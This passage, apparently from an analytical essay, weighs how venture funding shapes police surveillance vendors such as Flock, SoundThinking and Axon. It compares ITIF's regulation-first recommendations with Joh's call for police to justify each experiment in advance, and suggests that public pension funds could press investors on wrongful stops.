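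Some problems do seem closely tied to venture backing. Investors want a company to grow very large quickly, so a vendor's poor choice can reach thousands of towns before anybody notices it. Chicago's mistakes mostly affected only that city, whereas Flock's trial with the border agency gave the agency access to cameras in several states. Investors can also subsidise low prices or give the products away, as Ben Horowitz did in Las Vegas.

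Other problems come from private ownership or market power. SoundThinking's proposed buyout, for example, could end its public financial reporting with no venture money involved. Reno's eight-year agreement with Axon may tie the city to its supplier for longer than a Flock contract would have. Venture funding probably makes weak oversight spread faster and affect more people, but the secrecy and poor testing would exist without it.

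### The investors' defence

In a podcast from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a speaker named Sidhu presents Flock's plate readers, gunshot sensors and drones as a way to make policing proactive instead of reactive. The speakers also say that founders should spend time with officers on patrol, and that this matters more than any product specification. That is good advice for making a tool that police like, but founders wouldn't learn about a driver whom an officer had stopped by mistake, or a woman whose car an officer had tracked, unless they looked for those people too.

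ITIF argues that police can't find out which products work without trying them, and that some failures are unavoidable. It favors addressing misuse and bias with rules, including state limits on how long police keep data, federal testing for bias, and pilot studies before police adopt a product. It says bans would also deprive police of products that work.

Like ITIF, Joh doesn't want to prohibit police experiments. They differ mainly over the burden of proof. ITIF wants lawmakers to promote adoption while they write the rules, whereas Joh wants police to justify and limit each experiment before it affects residents. Her approach is safer for products that can lead to a gunpoint stop, because an apology afterwards can't undo the stop. But a slower start could delay tools that might save lives, such as gunshot sensors.

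All twelve of ITIF's recommendations are for government bodies, not investors. There is a democratic reason for this, since voters can remove a council member but not a venture partner, and a fund that decided which tools police may have would hold a power that nobody had given it.

That argument works only if elected officials know what they are regulating, and councils have repeatedly found out late. Andreessen Horowitz is also a large political donor, so it isn't merely waiting for lawmakers to decide. The UN principles ask investors to find out about harm, press the company to reduce it and report what they did, which would help a council decide without taking the decision away from it. The UN Working Group has also called for red lines against predictive policing and mass surveillance, and said that businesses can't outsource their human rights responsibilities, according to ReliefWeb.

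Venture investors could face such questions from the public pension funds that invest with them. Pension boards often meet in public and may include elected officials. They have little say in how a venture fund operates, but the firm needs them again when it raises its next fund. A board could ask the firm for the number of wrongful stops and misuse cases linked to each police supplier in its portfolio, and refuse to invest again if the firm didn't know.
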